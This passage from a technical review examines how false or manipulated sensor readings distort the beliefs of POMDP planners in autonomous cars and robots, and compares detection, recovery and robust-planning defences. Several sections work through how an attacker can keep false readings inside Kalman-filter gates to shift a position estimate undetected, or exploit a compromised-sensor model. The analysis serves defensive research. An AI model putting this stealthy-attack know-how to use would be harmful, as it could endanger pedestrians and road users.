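The search then runs each path forwards and multiplies the probabilities of its observations, P(o₁ | b₀, a₁) × P(o₂ | b₁, a₂) and so on. The product estimates a lower bound on the probability of a collision from the starting belief, because other sequences of observations could also lead to a collision.

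Finding the dangerous beliefs at the crosswalk needs no linear program in a simplified version where the car has to choose after its last reading. One step back, the dangerous beliefs are those that put the probability of "occupied" below 0.36, because one "clear" reading then makes the car go. The limit rises to 0.76 two steps back, with two "clear" readings, and to 0.95 three steps back, with three.

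The probabilities in such a calculation assume that no one has tampered with the sensors. If the planner starts with a 50% belief that someone is on the crosswalk, the chance that someone is there and the sensor wrongly reports "clear" twice is 0.5 × 0.15², or about 1.1%. If an attacker controls both readings, the chance of a collision from the same belief is 50%. The ranges are the same in both cases, but the backward search samples likely observations more often and can exclude the least likely ones through z, so it may miss some beliefs that only an attacker would exploit.

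Yildiz and colleagues applied the method to a car turning left at an intersection where another vehicle's intention is hidden. The model divides the area into 12 boxes and has three speeds, three intentions and three actions (accelerate, coast and brake). They estimated its transition and observation probabilities from 100,000 simulated runs. The tree contained 5,261 beliefs and went back two seconds from the collision. The median probability of crashing was 5.03% two seconds before the collision and 20.39% half a second before it.

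Yildiz and colleagues then retrained the policy on the dangerous beliefs, and the two medians fell to 1.41% and 0.000008%. A decrease is plausible, but the exact values may be unreliable because several rows of the results for the original policy list a maximum below the median, which is impossible. Contrary to the paper's claim, lowering the risk estimate also doesn't guarantee that the true risk won't rise. The estimate is a lower bound, and the risk from sequences missing from the tree could increase while the bound falls.

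The method can also serve as a warning system while the car drives. It finds the stored belief nearest to the car's current one and reports the collision probability calculated for it. This works if the car is uncertain for good reason. But after two false "clear" readings, the system would look up a belief in which the crosswalk is almost certainly empty. The reported probability would be too low, because the warning system relies on the same corrupted belief as the planner.

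### Likely failures, worst cases and dangerous beliefs

| Study | What the search looks for | What the tested system remembers |
|---|---|---|
| Koren and colleagues | The likeliest disturbances that cause a collision | Smoothed positions and speeds |
| Sadeghi and colleagues | The best-scoring detections that still cause a collision | Tracked positions and headings |
| Hanselmann and colleagues | Plausible detections that bring the planned path close to another object | Nothing in the planner |
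| Warner and colleagues | Likely noise sequences that cause a collision | Unknown, since the test treats the planner as a black box |
| Yildiz and colleagues | Beliefs from which a collision can follow | A full belief |

None of these searches measures how often a car would crash on real roads. Measuring that would require the total probability of all failures, under an error model that matches the real sensors. A search for likely failures can still help an engineer decide what to fix first.

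The worst cases matter more for deliberate attacks, because an attacker chooses the errors regardless of how often they occur naturally. The truck's stress-testing agent is a better model of such an attacker than the diffusion method, even though its noise was far less likely. That low probability would hinder an attacker only if the truck could detect implausible readings.

A map of dangerous beliefs shows when a false reading would do harm, so an engineer could use it to choose when to test false observations. Building one for POMCP or DESPOT would need a new method. The linear program relies on alpha vectors to determine which beliefs lead to a given action, but an online planner has to run a search to find its action, and POMCP's random sampling can produce different actions for the same belief.

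### What changes when the planner remembers

The collision rates in EMPERROR come from a planner that considers each frame by itself, so they don't apply directly to one that keeps a belief. Suppose the crosswalk sensor has correctly reported a pedestrian for a long time, and the model includes a 5% chance of change at each step. The probability of "occupied" has settled near 0.989. One false "clear" lowers it to 0.73, a second to 0.30 and a third to 0.077. A car that used this belief and had to choose at each step would go only after the third false reading, while one that treated every reading as true would go after the first.

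A belief protects much less against phantoms. On an empty crosswalk, a single false "occupied" reading raises the probability that it is occupied from about 0.011 to 0.27, and the car brakes. The next correct reading lowers the probability to 0.067, and the car can go again. The sudden braking that Hanselmann and colleagues observed could therefore also occur in a POMDP planner, although an isolated phantom would probably cause only a brief stop.

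Memory also helps more against random errors than against a steady bias. Suppose a tracker averages ten readings of a stationary car's position. If each reading has an independent error of about 1 metre, the average is typically off by about 0.32 metres. If every reading is instead shifted 1 metre to the left, the average is off by the full metre. A standard Kalman filter calculates the same uncertainty in both cases, because that calculation doesn't use the values of the readings. A POMDP planner that took its belief from this filter would start its simulations with the car in the wrong place. The leftward bias in the truck study and the gradual shifts in CARLA are therefore good candidates for tests on POMDP planners.

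The precise attacks in CARLA may transfer less well to POMCP, because Sadeghi and colleagues assume that a planner always responds to the same detections with the same action. POMCP samples randomly, so an attack that barely causes a crash in one search could fail in the next. This randomness would offer little protection against a large, steady bias, which changes the action values by more than the sampling error.

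The truck planner results apply most directly to how POMDP planners are tested. Random runs missed the collisions that directed searches found, so a POMDP planner that performs well under its own noise model may also have failures that a directed search would find. For example, Hi-Drive's low collision rates on recorded traffic don't show how it would respond to errors chosen to distort its belief.

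## Can false observations be caught or corrected before they reach the belief?

A reading that conflicts with the belief has a very small η, the normalising constant in Bayes' rule, so a filter can discard any reading whose η falls below a set limit. *Recursive Distributed Collaborative Aided Inertial Navigation* (2024) points out that such a consistency test needs no knowledge of the true state, but relies on the filter's estimate being sound.

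With a limit of 0.05, this test would never reject a reading from the crosswalk sensor. The sensor is wrong 15% of the time, so every reading has a probability of at least 0.15 whatever the belief. The filter would have to test several readings together. With the 5% chance of change used earlier, three false "clear" readings after a long run of correct "occupied" ones have a joint probability of about 0.042, just below the limit. By then, however, the belief already gives a 92% chance that the pedestrian has left. If the filter lets the three readings through, a fourth false "clear" has a probability of 0.77 and no longer looks unusual.

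### The test for a Gaussian sensor

The test works better on measured positions. Or (2025), in *Selection-Induced Contraction of Innovation Statistics in Gated Kalman Filters*, gives the standard form for a Kalman filter:

ν = z − Hx̂

S = HPHᵀ + R

accept the reading if νᵀS⁻¹ν ≤ τ

Here z is the reading, x̂ is the predicted state, and H converts a state into the reading it should produce. The innovation ν is the difference between the actual and predicted readings. Its expected spread S combines the uncertainty of the prediction, P, with the sensor noise, R. If the filter's models are correct, the squared normalised innovation νᵀS⁻¹ν follows a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom for each dimension of the reading. A limit of 6.63 in one dimension, or 9.21 in two, accepts 99% of correct readings.

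The filter can discard a reading above the limit, as in *Mobility-Aware Localization in mmWave Channel* (2025). *NDKF* (2025) also allows a milder response, which multiplies R by a factor above 1 so that the reading counts for less. A particle filter can get a similar effect by raising the reading's likelihood to a power below 1. (Annealed importance resampling also uses such powers, but it ends at 1 and so gives the reading its full weight.)

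An attacker can keep false readings within the limit. Suppose the predicted position of a car has a standard deviation of 0.3 metres and the sensor error has a standard deviation of 0.4 metres. S is then 0.25, and the 99% limit accepts any reading within 1.29 metres of the prediction. If every false reading lies at the same edge of that range, the filter moves its estimate by 0.46 metres each time, and the next prediction starts from the new estimate. Five readings move it by 2.3 metres without triggering an alarm.

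After the attack ends, the test delays recovery. The first correct reading is 2.3 metres from the prediction, which gives a squared normalised innovation above 20, so the filter discards it. The filter's uncertainty grows slightly with each rejection. In this example, it discards 18 correct readings before it accepts one, which takes nearly two seconds at ten readings a second.

A lower limit restricts the attacker more, as *Resilient Supervisory Control of Autonomous Intersections in the Presence of Sensor Attacks* (2016) shows for driverless intersections. Here, a 95% limit would reduce the accepted distance from 1.29 to 0.98 metres, but the filter would reject a correct reading every two seconds on average instead of every ten. Testing a whole window of readings can reveal a small, steady shift, but *Attack-Aware Multi-Sensor Integration Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicle Navigation Systems*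 (2017) notes that the window length involves a trade-off between response time and sensitivity. Even cumulative tests can miss an attack. *Attacks on Perception-Based Control Systems* (2022) derives conditions under which an attack can push a system out of its safe region and still be hard to detect, and includes lane keeping as an example.

Setting the limit is also difficult. Real sensors make large errors more often than a Gaussian model predicts, so *Model-Free Generative Stealthy Attacks on Safety-Critical Vehicle Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) takes its limit from recorded attack-free data instead of the chi-square table. Filters that adjust their noise estimate to the readings they have accepted have another problem, which Or identifies. The test has already removed the largest errors, so the remaining readings make the sensor look more precise than it is. By Or's formula, a 95% limit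 on a two-dimensional position makes the variance of these readings about 16% too small. If the filter lowers its noise estimate to match, the test becomes stricter and rejects more correct readings.

### When a real pedestrian looks like an error

A test that discards improbable observations can also discard a true detection of a pedestrian stepping out from behind a van. Suppose the belief gives a probability of 1 in 1,000 that a pedestrian is at that spot. The sensor detects 90% of pedestrians and reports a phantom there once in 1,000 frames. The detection then has a probability of only 0.0019, so a test that rejects observations with a probability below 1% discards it. Bayes' rule would have raised the probability of a pedestrian from 0.1% to 47%, more than enough to make the car brake. The next detection fails the test as well, because the belief hasn't changed.

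The filter could wait for three detections in the same place before accepting a new object, but at ten readings a second, a car moving at 10 metres per second would travel about 3 metres during the wait. A designer could instead require this confirmation only for readings that make the road look safer. The car would then react immediately to every new detection, whether it was a real pedestrian or a phantom.

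### Several sensors on one crosswalk

Suppose three independent sensors, each with 85% accuracy, watch an occupied crosswalk. Two correctly report "occupied" and the attacker makes the third report "clear". If p starts at 0.5, the false reading cancels one of the correct ones, so p rises to 0.85 and the car brakes. If two of the three readings are false instead, p falls to 0.15, but the car still brakes. If the next round also has two false readings and one correct one, p falls to 0.030 and the car goes.

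Redundancy is less effective against needless stops. On a clear crosswalk, two correct readings and one false "occupied" also leave p at 0.15, so the car brakes. The car needs a fourth sensor, giving three correct readings against the false one, to bring p down to 0.030.

All of these figures assume independent errors. If all three sensors share a weakness, such as a camera network that fails in low sun, the planner counts one mistake three times. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a shared fault that makes all three sensors report "clear", in addition to their ordinary errors. After three "clear" readings, a planner that assumes independence calculates p as 0.0055 and goes. The correct value is 0.14, at which the car should brake. *A Markov Decision Process Model for Intrusion Tolerance Problems* (2025) therefore includes the correlations among detectors in the observation model of a POMDP.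 An engineer would have to estimate these correlations, and shared faults may be too rare to measure well.

### Planning when at least one sensor is right

Bezzo, Du and colleagues (2015), in *A Markovian Approach for Attack Resilient Control of Mobile Robotic Systems*, let the attacker control all but one of a drone's N position sensors. At least one sensor is correct, but the drone doesn't know which. The planner gives each reported position a confidence C equal to the share of sensors that report it. If two of three sensors report position s₁ and one reports s₂, the confidences are 2/3 and 1/3. The value of an action a is then

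Σᵢ C(sᵢ) [ Rₐ(sᵢ) + γ Σₛ′ Pₐ(sᵢ, s′) V(s′) ]

where Pₐ is the probability of moving from one position to another and V(s′) is the value of being at s′ and knowing it. Like QMDP, this formula assumes that the uncertainty disappears after one step.

Bezzo, Du and colleagues say that the problem is not a POMDP, because one sensor always shows the full state. But the drone can't tell which sensor that is, so the confidences serve as a belief. The planner rebuilds this belief at every step from the latest readings alone, whereas a POMDP planner could also use earlier readings to work out which sensor has been wrong.

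When many sensors are attacked, the method depends on a large penalty. *A Stochastic Approach for Attack Resilient UAV Motion Planning* (Bezzo, Weimer and colleagues, 2016) gives two conditions that together ensure the drone avoids a forbidden cell at the next step. First, at least one action must have no chance of leading to that cell from any reported position. Second, the penalty must exceed a threshold, which is the reward for reaching the goal divided by the smallest product of a confidence and a transition probability. For a goal reward of 100, a confidence of 1/3 and a transition probability of 0.1, the penalty must exceed 3,000.

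In one of the 2015 simulations, the drone flew into a forbidden cell because the penalty of 100 was far too small compared with the goal reward of a million. In another, with a penalty of 10¹⁸, it avoided the forbidden cells but got stuck before reaching the goal. The hardware test was modest. The drone had only one position estimate, so the researchers duplicated it and falsified one copy.

A car that used these confidences at the crosswalk would brake after one false "occupied" unless at least 11 other sensors reported "clear". The assumption of one correct sensor is also harder to meet in traffic, where a parked van can hide a pedestrian from every sensor on the car.

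### Estimating the true positions of obstacles

A recovery module replaces a suspicious reading with an estimate of the true one instead of rejecting it. *Robust motion planning for mobile robots under attacks against obstacle localization* (Wu, Tang and colleagues, 2024) presents ObsGAN-DRL, a system for mobile robots that includes such a module. A neural network called the generator receives an obstacle's previous position and velocity, along with its newly reported position, and outputs a corrected position. During training, a second network learns to distinguish these outputs from real positions, while the generator learns to produce outputs that the second network classifies as real and that stay close to the true values. A learned policy then uses the corrected positions to choose the robot's velocity.

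Wu and colleagues tested two attacks, each active from the fifth time step on. One adds a random offset to each obstacle's position, and the other replaces it with a random position. The table gives collision rates for simulated runs with 1 to 10 obstacles.

| Attack | Without the module | With the module |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.2% | 4.5% |
| Random offset | 31.7% | 4.5% |
| Random position | 47.8% | 3.7% |

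The module has no attack detector and corrects every position, so it raises the collision rate when there is no attack. By these figures, it lowers the overall collision rate only if random offsets affect more than about 11% of runs, or random positions more than about 7%.

The collision rate with the module is nearly the same in all three rows, probably because the generator learned to ignore the reported positions and extrapolate from the previous position and velocity. Wu and colleagues trained it on reported positions that were always random and so contained no useful information. Extrapolation works in their tests because the attacks leave the velocities intact and begin only after the robot has received several correct positions. It would fail if the attacker also falsified velocities, and it would not help with a pedestrian who has just appeared.

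When a Kalman filter replaced the generator, the robot succeeded in 69% of runs under either attack. With a 50-particle filter it succeeded in 60% under either attack, compared with 68% under random offsets with no defence. A Kalman filter given the true velocities and the noise level should handle independent Gaussian offsets well, so these results may reflect the filters' settings more than filtering itself. The module also raised the success rate of ORCA, a conventional planner, from 17% to 91% under random offsets, though neither ORCA nor the other planners kept a belief.

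### Recovering the inputs of traffic signals

*MDRC* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) recovers corrupted observations for traffic signal control, which, like autonomous driving, depends on vehicle sensors. It uses a diffusion model, a neural network that removes noise from its input in many small steps. The model reconstructs the traffic counts from the corrupted ones and from earlier states and signal actions, then passes the result to an unchanged signal controller. When sensors have failed, it fills in the missing values and keeps the known ones. Li and colleagues train it on several cities so that it can adapt to a new one with little data.

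The simulated attacks were random noise, alterations chosen by querying the controller, and the loss of a quarter or half of the sensors. Compared with RobustLight, an earlier diffusion-based method, MDRC reduced average travel time by 6.8% under noise and alterations and by 12.8% under sensor loss. In its best case against alterations, travel time was 26% lower than with RobustLight and 45% lower than without recovery.

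The results varied widely between cities and controllers. In two of the test datasets, under strong uniform noise, travel times with one rule-based controller were about 4% longer with MDRC than with the corrupted readings. In another case, with half the sensors missing, travel time was about two and a half times that of a fixed timetable, which uses no sensors.

MDRC also needs a separate detector to trigger it. Li and colleagues tested recovery without one, applying it directly to attacked readings, so their results don't include missed attacks or the effects of false alarms. Speed is less of an obstacle, since one reconstruction takes about 28 milliseconds and would fit within the tenth of a second Hi-Drive has for each plan, although a driving scene might need a larger model.

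### What a POMDP planner would need

A belief update needs both the corrected value and the probability that the module would output it in each possible state. Suppose the module outputs "clear" during an attack that leaves its outputs right only 60% of the time. If p starts at 0.50, it should fall to 0.40, but a planner that treats the output as an ordinary reading with 85% accuracy will lower it to 0.15. The module's errors also differ from the sensor's, so someone would have to measure them separately. In image classification, for example, *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) reports that cleaning methods mostly smooth or redirect an alteration and rarely restore the original response.

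The outputs are not independent over time either. Both modules use earlier states, so a mistake can carry over from one output to the next. A filter that treats the outputs as independent would then become too certain of a wrong position, as it does with a steady sensor bias.

A diffusion model can produce several different reconstructions of the same reading, which seems closer to what a planner needs, but their proportions also reflect the model's prior. Suppose the model's prior probability of a pedestrian on the crosswalk is 10%, and 40% of the reconstructions after the reading contain one. The odds have risen from 1/9 to 2/3, so the reading is six times as likely if the crosswalk is occupied as if it is clear. A planner that received only the most common reconstruction, "clear", would update its belief in the wrong direction. To use the reconstructions properly, a planner would have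 to divide out the model's prior to recover the likelihood, which neither Wu and colleagues nor Li and colleagues supply.

### Attackers who know the module

Neither ObsGAN-DRL nor MDRC has been tested against an attacker who targets its recovery module. The attacks on ObsGAN-DRL are random, and the attacker in the MDRC tests can query the signal controller but not the recovery module. *Keep It Real* (2025) warns that a defence tested only against older attacks probably looks stronger than it is.

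Studies of image inputs support that warning. *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that an attacker who knew the policy and its defences cut the rewards of learned policies by more than half, even when a diffusion model reconstructed the inputs. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tested software agents that read web pages as images. When the attacker knew about the defence, the agents' accuracy fell from 40% to 8% if the defence was image compression and to 12% if it was added noise. These results don't show how ObsGAN-DRL or MDRC would perform, but they make the published success rates a poor guide to performance against a determined attacker.

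If an attacker can make an occupied crosswalk produce exactly the readings that a clear one would, no module that receives only those readings can distinguish the two cases. The correction then has to come from a source the attacker doesn't control, such as the car's own lidar when the false data arrive from another car.

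## Can a planner allow for observations it cannot trust?

A planner that can neither reject nor repair a false reading can still give it less weight. The simplest way is to assume the sensor is less accurate than it is. If the crosswalk planner assumes an accuracy of 0.6 instead of 0.85, two false "clear" readings lower the probability of "occupied" only from 0.5 to 0.31, and the car brakes.

Each "clear" reading now divides the odds of "occupied" by only 1.5, and the car goes when those odds fall below 1/10. Five readings lower the odds to 1/7.6 and six lower them to 1/11.4, so the car now needs six "clear" readings instead of two, and an attacker needs six false ones to make it go.

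On a clear road, requiring six more "clear" readings than "occupied" ones, instead of two more, adds more than four readings. A sensor that is right 85% of the time sometimes reports "occupied" by mistake, and each such reading cancels a "clear" one. The car therefore needs 8.6 readings on average to reach a lead of six, compared with 2.9 for a lead of two.

The car can even end up waiting forever. With the 5% chance of change at each step used earlier, a long run of "clear" readings lowers p, the probability of "occupied", only to about 0.094. The car goes only if p is below 0.091, so it never goes.

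The assumed accuracy also changes the search. At p = 0.15, one more reading is worth about 5.0 to a planner that assumes an accuracy of 0.85. If the planner assumes 0.6 and looks only one reading ahead, checking again is worth nothing, because even a "clear" reading would leave p at 0.105, still above the limit. However, the lower assumed accuracy helps particle filters, because they are less likely to lose the pedestrian. After two false "clear" readings, the chance that 30 particles drawn from the belief include no pedestrian is 40% with an assumed accuracy of 0.85, but about 1 in 60,000 with 0.6.

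A designer could be pessimistic only about missed pedestrians. Suppose the model assumes that the sensor misses 40% of them but reports a phantom only 15% of the time. A "clear" reading then divides the odds of a pedestrian by 2.1, and an "occupied" reading multiplies them by 4. Two false "clear" readings leave p at 0.18, and the car needs four "clear" readings in a row before it goes.

### A hidden state for a compromised sensor

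A lower accuracy still treats errors as independent, whereas a fault or an attack usually lasts. A planner can represent this by adding a hidden variable for the condition of the sensor. Suppose a compromised sensor always reports "clear", and let c be the initial probability that the sensor is compromised. If neither the crosswalk nor the sensor's condition changes, the probability of "occupied" after n "clear" readings in a row is

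p = [(1 − c) · 0.15ⁿ + c] / [(1 − c)(0.15ⁿ + 0.85ⁿ) + 2c]

The first term in the numerator covers a working sensor that made n mistakes in a row. The second covers a compromised sensor, which always reports "clear".

| "Clear" readings in a row | p if c = 0 | p if c = 1% | p if c = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.157 | 0.214 |
| 2 | 0.030 | 0.043 | 0.138 |
| 3 | 0.0055 | 0.021 | 0.136 |
| 5 | 0.00017 | 0.022 | 0.167 |
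| 15 | almost 0 | 0.094 | 0.359 |

With c at 10%, p never falls below 0.136, so no run of "clear" readings lets the car go. With c at 1%, two "clear" readings are enough, and the attack works again. The attack works only when c is below about 6%.

In a long run of "clear" readings, p rises again because a working sensor would probably have made a mistake by then. With c at 1%, the car would go after 2 to 14 "clear" readings, but not after 15.

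As a result, with c at 10%, a car at a clear crosswalk with a working sensor has to wait for a false "occupied" reading, which takes 6.7 readings on average. That reading rules out the kind of compromise the model describes, so later "clear" readings count in full. An attacker who knows the model can exploit this by letting one true "occupied" reading through and then sending three false "clear" ones. The planner rules out the compromised state, p falls to 0.030, and the car goes.

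The designer could close this gap by assuming that a compromised sensor imitates a working sensor at a clear crosswalk, including the working sensor's mistakes. No sequence of readings can then push p below c / (1 + c). For c = 10% this floor is exactly 1/11, so the car never goes. For c = 1% it is 0.0099, so the attack succeeds. The outcome depends on the initial probability of an attack, and a designer is unlikely to have good data on that.

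A rare state can also be missing from a particle set. If c is 1%, there is a 37% chance that none of 100 initial particles has a compromised sensor.

### How much error can a policy tolerate?

Choosing a pessimistic model is easier if the designer knows how much sensor error a policy can withstand. Kraske, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations*, call this the Policy Observation Robustness Problem. The designer supplies a policy, a nominal observation model O and the largest acceptable loss of value, Δ. The answer is the largest δ for which the policy loses no more than Δ under any observation model O′ that satisfies

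|O′(o | s′, a) − O(o | s′, a)| ≤ δ

for every observation, state and action. The policy stays the same throughout, so it goes on acting as if O were correct.

Take a simple policy for the crosswalk: read twice, and go only if both readings are "clear". If the crosswalk is equally likely to be clear or occupied, the average reward in the worst case is

5(0.85 − δ)² − 50(0.15 + δ)²

The policy's reward is about 2.5 with the nominal sensor and falls to zero, the reward for always braking, at δ = 0.09. The sensor's accuracy can therefore fall from 0.85 to about 0.76 before the policy becomes worse than always braking. A policy that waits for six "clear" readings out of six has a lower reward with the nominal sensor, about 1.9, but its reward doesn't fall to zero until δ reaches 0.26.

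An attacker who turns every "occupied" reading into "clear" changes a probability by 0.85, far more than either policy tolerates. So does an attacker who is certain to falsify a single reading at the decisive moment, even if all the others are correct. The measure is therefore better suited to a sensor that slowly degrades than to a well-timed attack.

Kraske and colleagues study two variants. In the sticky variant, the error depends only on the state and the action and stays the same at every step, as with a badly calibrated sensor. In the non-sticky variant, the error can also depend on the history, so it can change as the policy gathers information. This gives the adversary more options, so the tolerable δ is never larger than in the sticky variant.

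Their small rover example shows how the sticky and non-sticky variants can differ. The rover measures the grain size of some sand, then its texture, and decides whether to cross. It can cross if the grains are large and smooth or small and angular. Suppose they are large and angular, so the rover would get stuck. It would wrongly cross after a correct "large" and a false "smooth", or after a false "small" and a correct "angular". A non-sticky adversary can make false texture readings common after "large" and rare after "small", while a sticky one must use the same error rate in both cases. If the designer accepts a 10% loss of value, the tolerable δ is 0.1006 in the non-sticky variant and 0.1078 in the sticky one.

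The method finds δ by bisection. It tests the midpoint between 0 and 1, keeps the half that contains the boundary, and repeats. About 24 tests locate δ to within 10⁻⁷. Bisection works because raising δ adds observation models to the set without removing any, so the worst-case value never rises.

Each test has to find the worst observation model for one value of δ. Kraske and colleagues make this manageable by requiring the policy to be a finite-state controller, a fixed set of nodes in which each node specifies an action and each observation determines the next node. They prove that a non-sticky adversary gains nothing from knowing the full history if it knows the current node. The problem then becomes a Markov chain whose observation probabilities can vary within intervals, and computing time grows only polynomially with the size of the chain. In the sticky variant, the same unknown probability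 can appear at many nodes, so computing time can grow exponentially.

On a rock-sampling problem, the non-sticky method handled a chain with 1.5 million states in about half an hour. The sticky method took three and a half hours on a smaller version of that problem, and it ran out of memory on a tiger problem with only 14 states.

The results differ greatly between problems:

- In the tiger problem, an error of only 0.003 in the observation probabilities can cost 5% of the value, and an error of 0.047 can cost 85%.
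- In rock sampling on a 5 × 5 grid, a 5% loss requires an error of 0.14, and no error can cost more than 35%, presumably because the rover can still collect the reward for leaving.
- In a larger version of the sand example, a designer who accepts a 20% loss can tolerate an error of 0.2. In the worst case, the rover more often takes an unnecessary detour around passable sand and more often gets stuck in impassable sand.
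- In a medical example, a cancer test misses 20% of early cancers and gives false alarms in 5% of healthy patients. The treatment policy yields 98.5 quality-adjusted life years. No error in the test can cost more than about 48 of them.

In a factory example, one inspection policy relies on a machine with 99% accuracy, and another is designed for a machine with 90.2% accuracy. Each passes about one in 100 faulty parts when used with its intended machine. The policy for the less accurate machine tolerates much more measurement error, presumably because it measures a part more than once. The crosswalk policies differ in the same way.

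The method has a serious gap for driving. If the nominal model gives an observation zero probability in some state, every alternative model does too. A model that never produces phantoms therefore can't be tested against them. If the nominal model assumes perfect readings, as some of the driving planners do for positions, there is no alternative to test, and the method returns the best possible score, δ = 1. A designer would have to start with a nominal model that already includes the important kinds of error.

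It also doesn't apply directly to POMCP or DESPOT, which run a new search for each action and have no fixed list of nodes. In principle, a designer could run the planner in advance for every possible history and store its choices as a controller. But even with only two possible observations per step, there are 1,024 sequences after ten steps, and with continuous observations the number is unlimited. The resulting δ would also apply only to the stored choices, not to the searches the car runs on the road.

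### Worst-case planning

A planner could instead assume that an adversary will choose the worst permitted error, and look for a policy that works anyway. *Synthesizing Attack-Aware Control and Active Sensing Strategies under Reactive Sensor Attacks* (Udupa, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2022) does this for the sensor-blocking game introduced earlier. In its version, the robot knows which sensors the attacker has blocked, and its belief is the set of states it hasn't ruled out.

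The solution is a strategy that reaches the goal with probability one, whatever the attacker blocks. The algorithm tracks pairs of a true state and a belief. It first removes the pairs from which the attacker could win even if the robot saw everything. It then repeatedly removes pairs from which the robot can't guarantee staying among the remaining pairs while also having some chance of getting closer to the goal. The robot may use an action only if that action is acceptable in every state in its belief. In the pairs that remain, the robot chooses at random among the acceptable actions, giving each a positive probability.

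In an example with five sensors, the robot can guarantee success from five of its possible starting states when there is no attack. If the attacker can block either sensor B or sensor E, the robot can still guarantee success from all five states, but it has to query different sensors. From one of these states, for instance, querying B and E is no longer safe, because the attacker can block E and leave the robot unable to distinguish two states that require different actions. If the attacker can block any one of the five sensors, the robot can no longer guarantee success from that starting state.

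The guarantee depends on the true state always remaining in the belief, as it does when the attacker can only block sensors. If the crosswalk is occupied, a single false "clear" would remove the true state from the belief, and the guarantee would fail. If a car relied on this sensor alone and kept every state that a false reading might conceal, it could never rule out a pedestrian and would never go.

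The method is also limited to small problems, because the number of possible beliefs, each a set of states, doubles with every added state. If ten places may each hold a pedestrian, there are 1,024 states and 2¹⁰²⁴ possible beliefs.

*On Minimizing Adversarial Counterfactual Error in Adversarial RL* proposes a less extreme way to train policies. It argues that planning for the worst case makes an agent too cautious when there is no attack, and that the agent should instead keep a belief about which true states could lie behind an altered observation. If the agent observes s₀ and has belief b about the true state, the adversarial counterfactual error is V(s₀) − U(b), where V(s₀) is the policy's value if the observation is true and there is no attacker, and U(b) is its value under the belief when there is an attacker.

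Training maximises the ordinary reward minus λ times an estimate of this error, so a larger λ makes the policy more cautious. Suppose the crosswalk sensor reports "clear" but the belief assigns probability p to a pedestrian being there. Going appears to earn 10 but earns 10 − 110p on average, so the error is 110p. With λ = 1, the score for going is 10 − 110p, which is the expected reward that a POMDP planner with this belief would calculate. The added protection at λ = 1 therefore comes entirely from a belief that allows for the attack.

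The error estimate adds up the differences in immediate reward over time but leaves out some of the attack's effect on later states. A theorem bounds this omission by γKΞ / (1 − γ), where K is the highest value of any state and Ξ bounds how much the attack changes the probabilities of the next observed state. This bound can be very loose. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, K can be as high as 100, and a Ξ of only 0.01 gives a bound of 99.

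According to the abstract, the method significantly outperforms earlier ones on simulated robots, Atari games and a highway-driving task. However, its policy is trained to be cautious before use and doesn't search a tree. The method also assumes that the true state is close to the observed one, which is more reasonable when a car's observed position is off by half a metre than when a pedestrian is missing from the planner's input.

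### Robust Monte Carlo tree search

Worst-case planning has also been applied to online search. Rostov and Kaisers' *Robust Online Planning with Imperfect Models* presents a Monte Carlo tree search that allows for errors in the transition probabilities. *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning Through Monte-Carlo Planning* (Dam, Panaganti and colleagues, ICML 2025) presents one that also allows for errors in the rewards. Dam and colleagues describe theirs as the first algorithm of this kind, although Rostov and Kaisers' work preceded it.

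Dam and colleagues replace the usual average over the next states with the lowest average that any transition model within a set distance of the estimated one could produce:

Q(s, a) = R_worst(s, a) + γ · min over P of Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

The error in the estimated value at the root provably shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of simulations. This is the same rate as for a comparable search that doesn't account for the worst case.

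The experiments compared the robust planner with an ordinary one when the transition model was wrong. In Frozen Lake, an agent crosses a slippery grid with holes. When the model assumed a 30% chance of slipping and the real chance was 10%, the ordinary planner reached the goal in 15% of runs, and the robust planner reached it in 58% with its best distance measure. In a gambling problem, the ordinary planner staked everything on one bet if its model gave favourable odds, and did very badly when the real odds were worse. The robust planner spread its money over smaller bets.

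Robustness may not explain the whole gain in Frozen Lake. When the model was exactly right, at 30%, the best robust version succeeded in 35% of runs, compared with 10% for the ordinary planner. With a correct model and enough simulations, the ordinary planner should have performed close to the best possible, so its search had probably not converged.

Both robust planners start from a known state and have no observation model. If a false reading shows the crosswalk as clear, every simulation starts with a clear crosswalk. Allowing for errors in the transition probabilities can still happen to help. Suppose there is a 5% chance that someone steps onto the crosswalk just after the car decides to go. Going is then worth 4.5. If the worst case raises the probability of "occupied" by another 10 percentage points, going is worth −6.5 and the car brakes. But it then brakes at every clear crosswalk,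 since repeated "clear" readings can't make the planner more confident.

None of these worst-case methods handles a false observation at the root of an online POMDP search. Assuming worst-case observations inside the tree would prepare the planner for future false readings, but it wouldn't change a belief that past ones had already distorted.

A planner could allow for false readings directly by starting its search from several beliefs instead of one. If it allows for one false reading among those received, two "clear" readings at the crosswalk could mean p = 0.030 or, with one of them reversed, p = 0.5. Braking is acceptable in both cases. After four "clear" readings, reversing one still leaves a lead of two, so p is 0.030 even in the worse belief and the car can go. Each additional false reading that the planner allows for requires two more "clear" readings before the car can go.

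The timing of a false reading also matters in traffic, so a planner that allows for up to two false readings out of ten would have to search from 56 root beliefs. An attacker who falsifies more readings than the planner allows for could still make the car go.

### Weighting bad outcomes more heavily

After two false "clear" readings, an ordinary planner goes because it averages over all outcomes. A planner that gave more weight to the 3% chance of a pedestrian might brake. *Online Risk-Averse Planning in POMDPs Using Iterated CVaR Value Function* (Pariente and Indelman, 2026) modifies POMCPOW and PFT-DPW to build such planners.

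Their measure is the conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average of the worst fraction α of outcomes. With α = 0.1, only the worst 10% count, and α = 1 gives the ordinary average. The planners minimise costs, which are negative rewards. For belief b and action a,

Q(b, a) = c(b, a) + γ · CVaRα[V(b′)]

where b′ is the belief after the next observation. The planner applies CVaR again at every level of the tree.

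The extra weight applies only to the second term, so the immediate cost c(b, a) is still an ordinary average over the current belief. In the crosswalk example, the whole reward for going is immediate, so going is worth 6.7 for every α, and the car drives into the pedestrian.

The result changes if the collision counts one step later and the next observation reveals it. With α = 0.1, the worst 10% of outcomes then consists of the 3% in which the car hits someone and another 7% in which it doesn't. The average is

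(0.03 × (−100) + 0.07 × 10) / 0.1 = −23

and the car brakes. In general, the limit for going drops from 1/11 to α/11, here about 0.009. A third false reading lowers p to 0.0055 and the car goes, so this degree of caution costs the attacker just one more reading.

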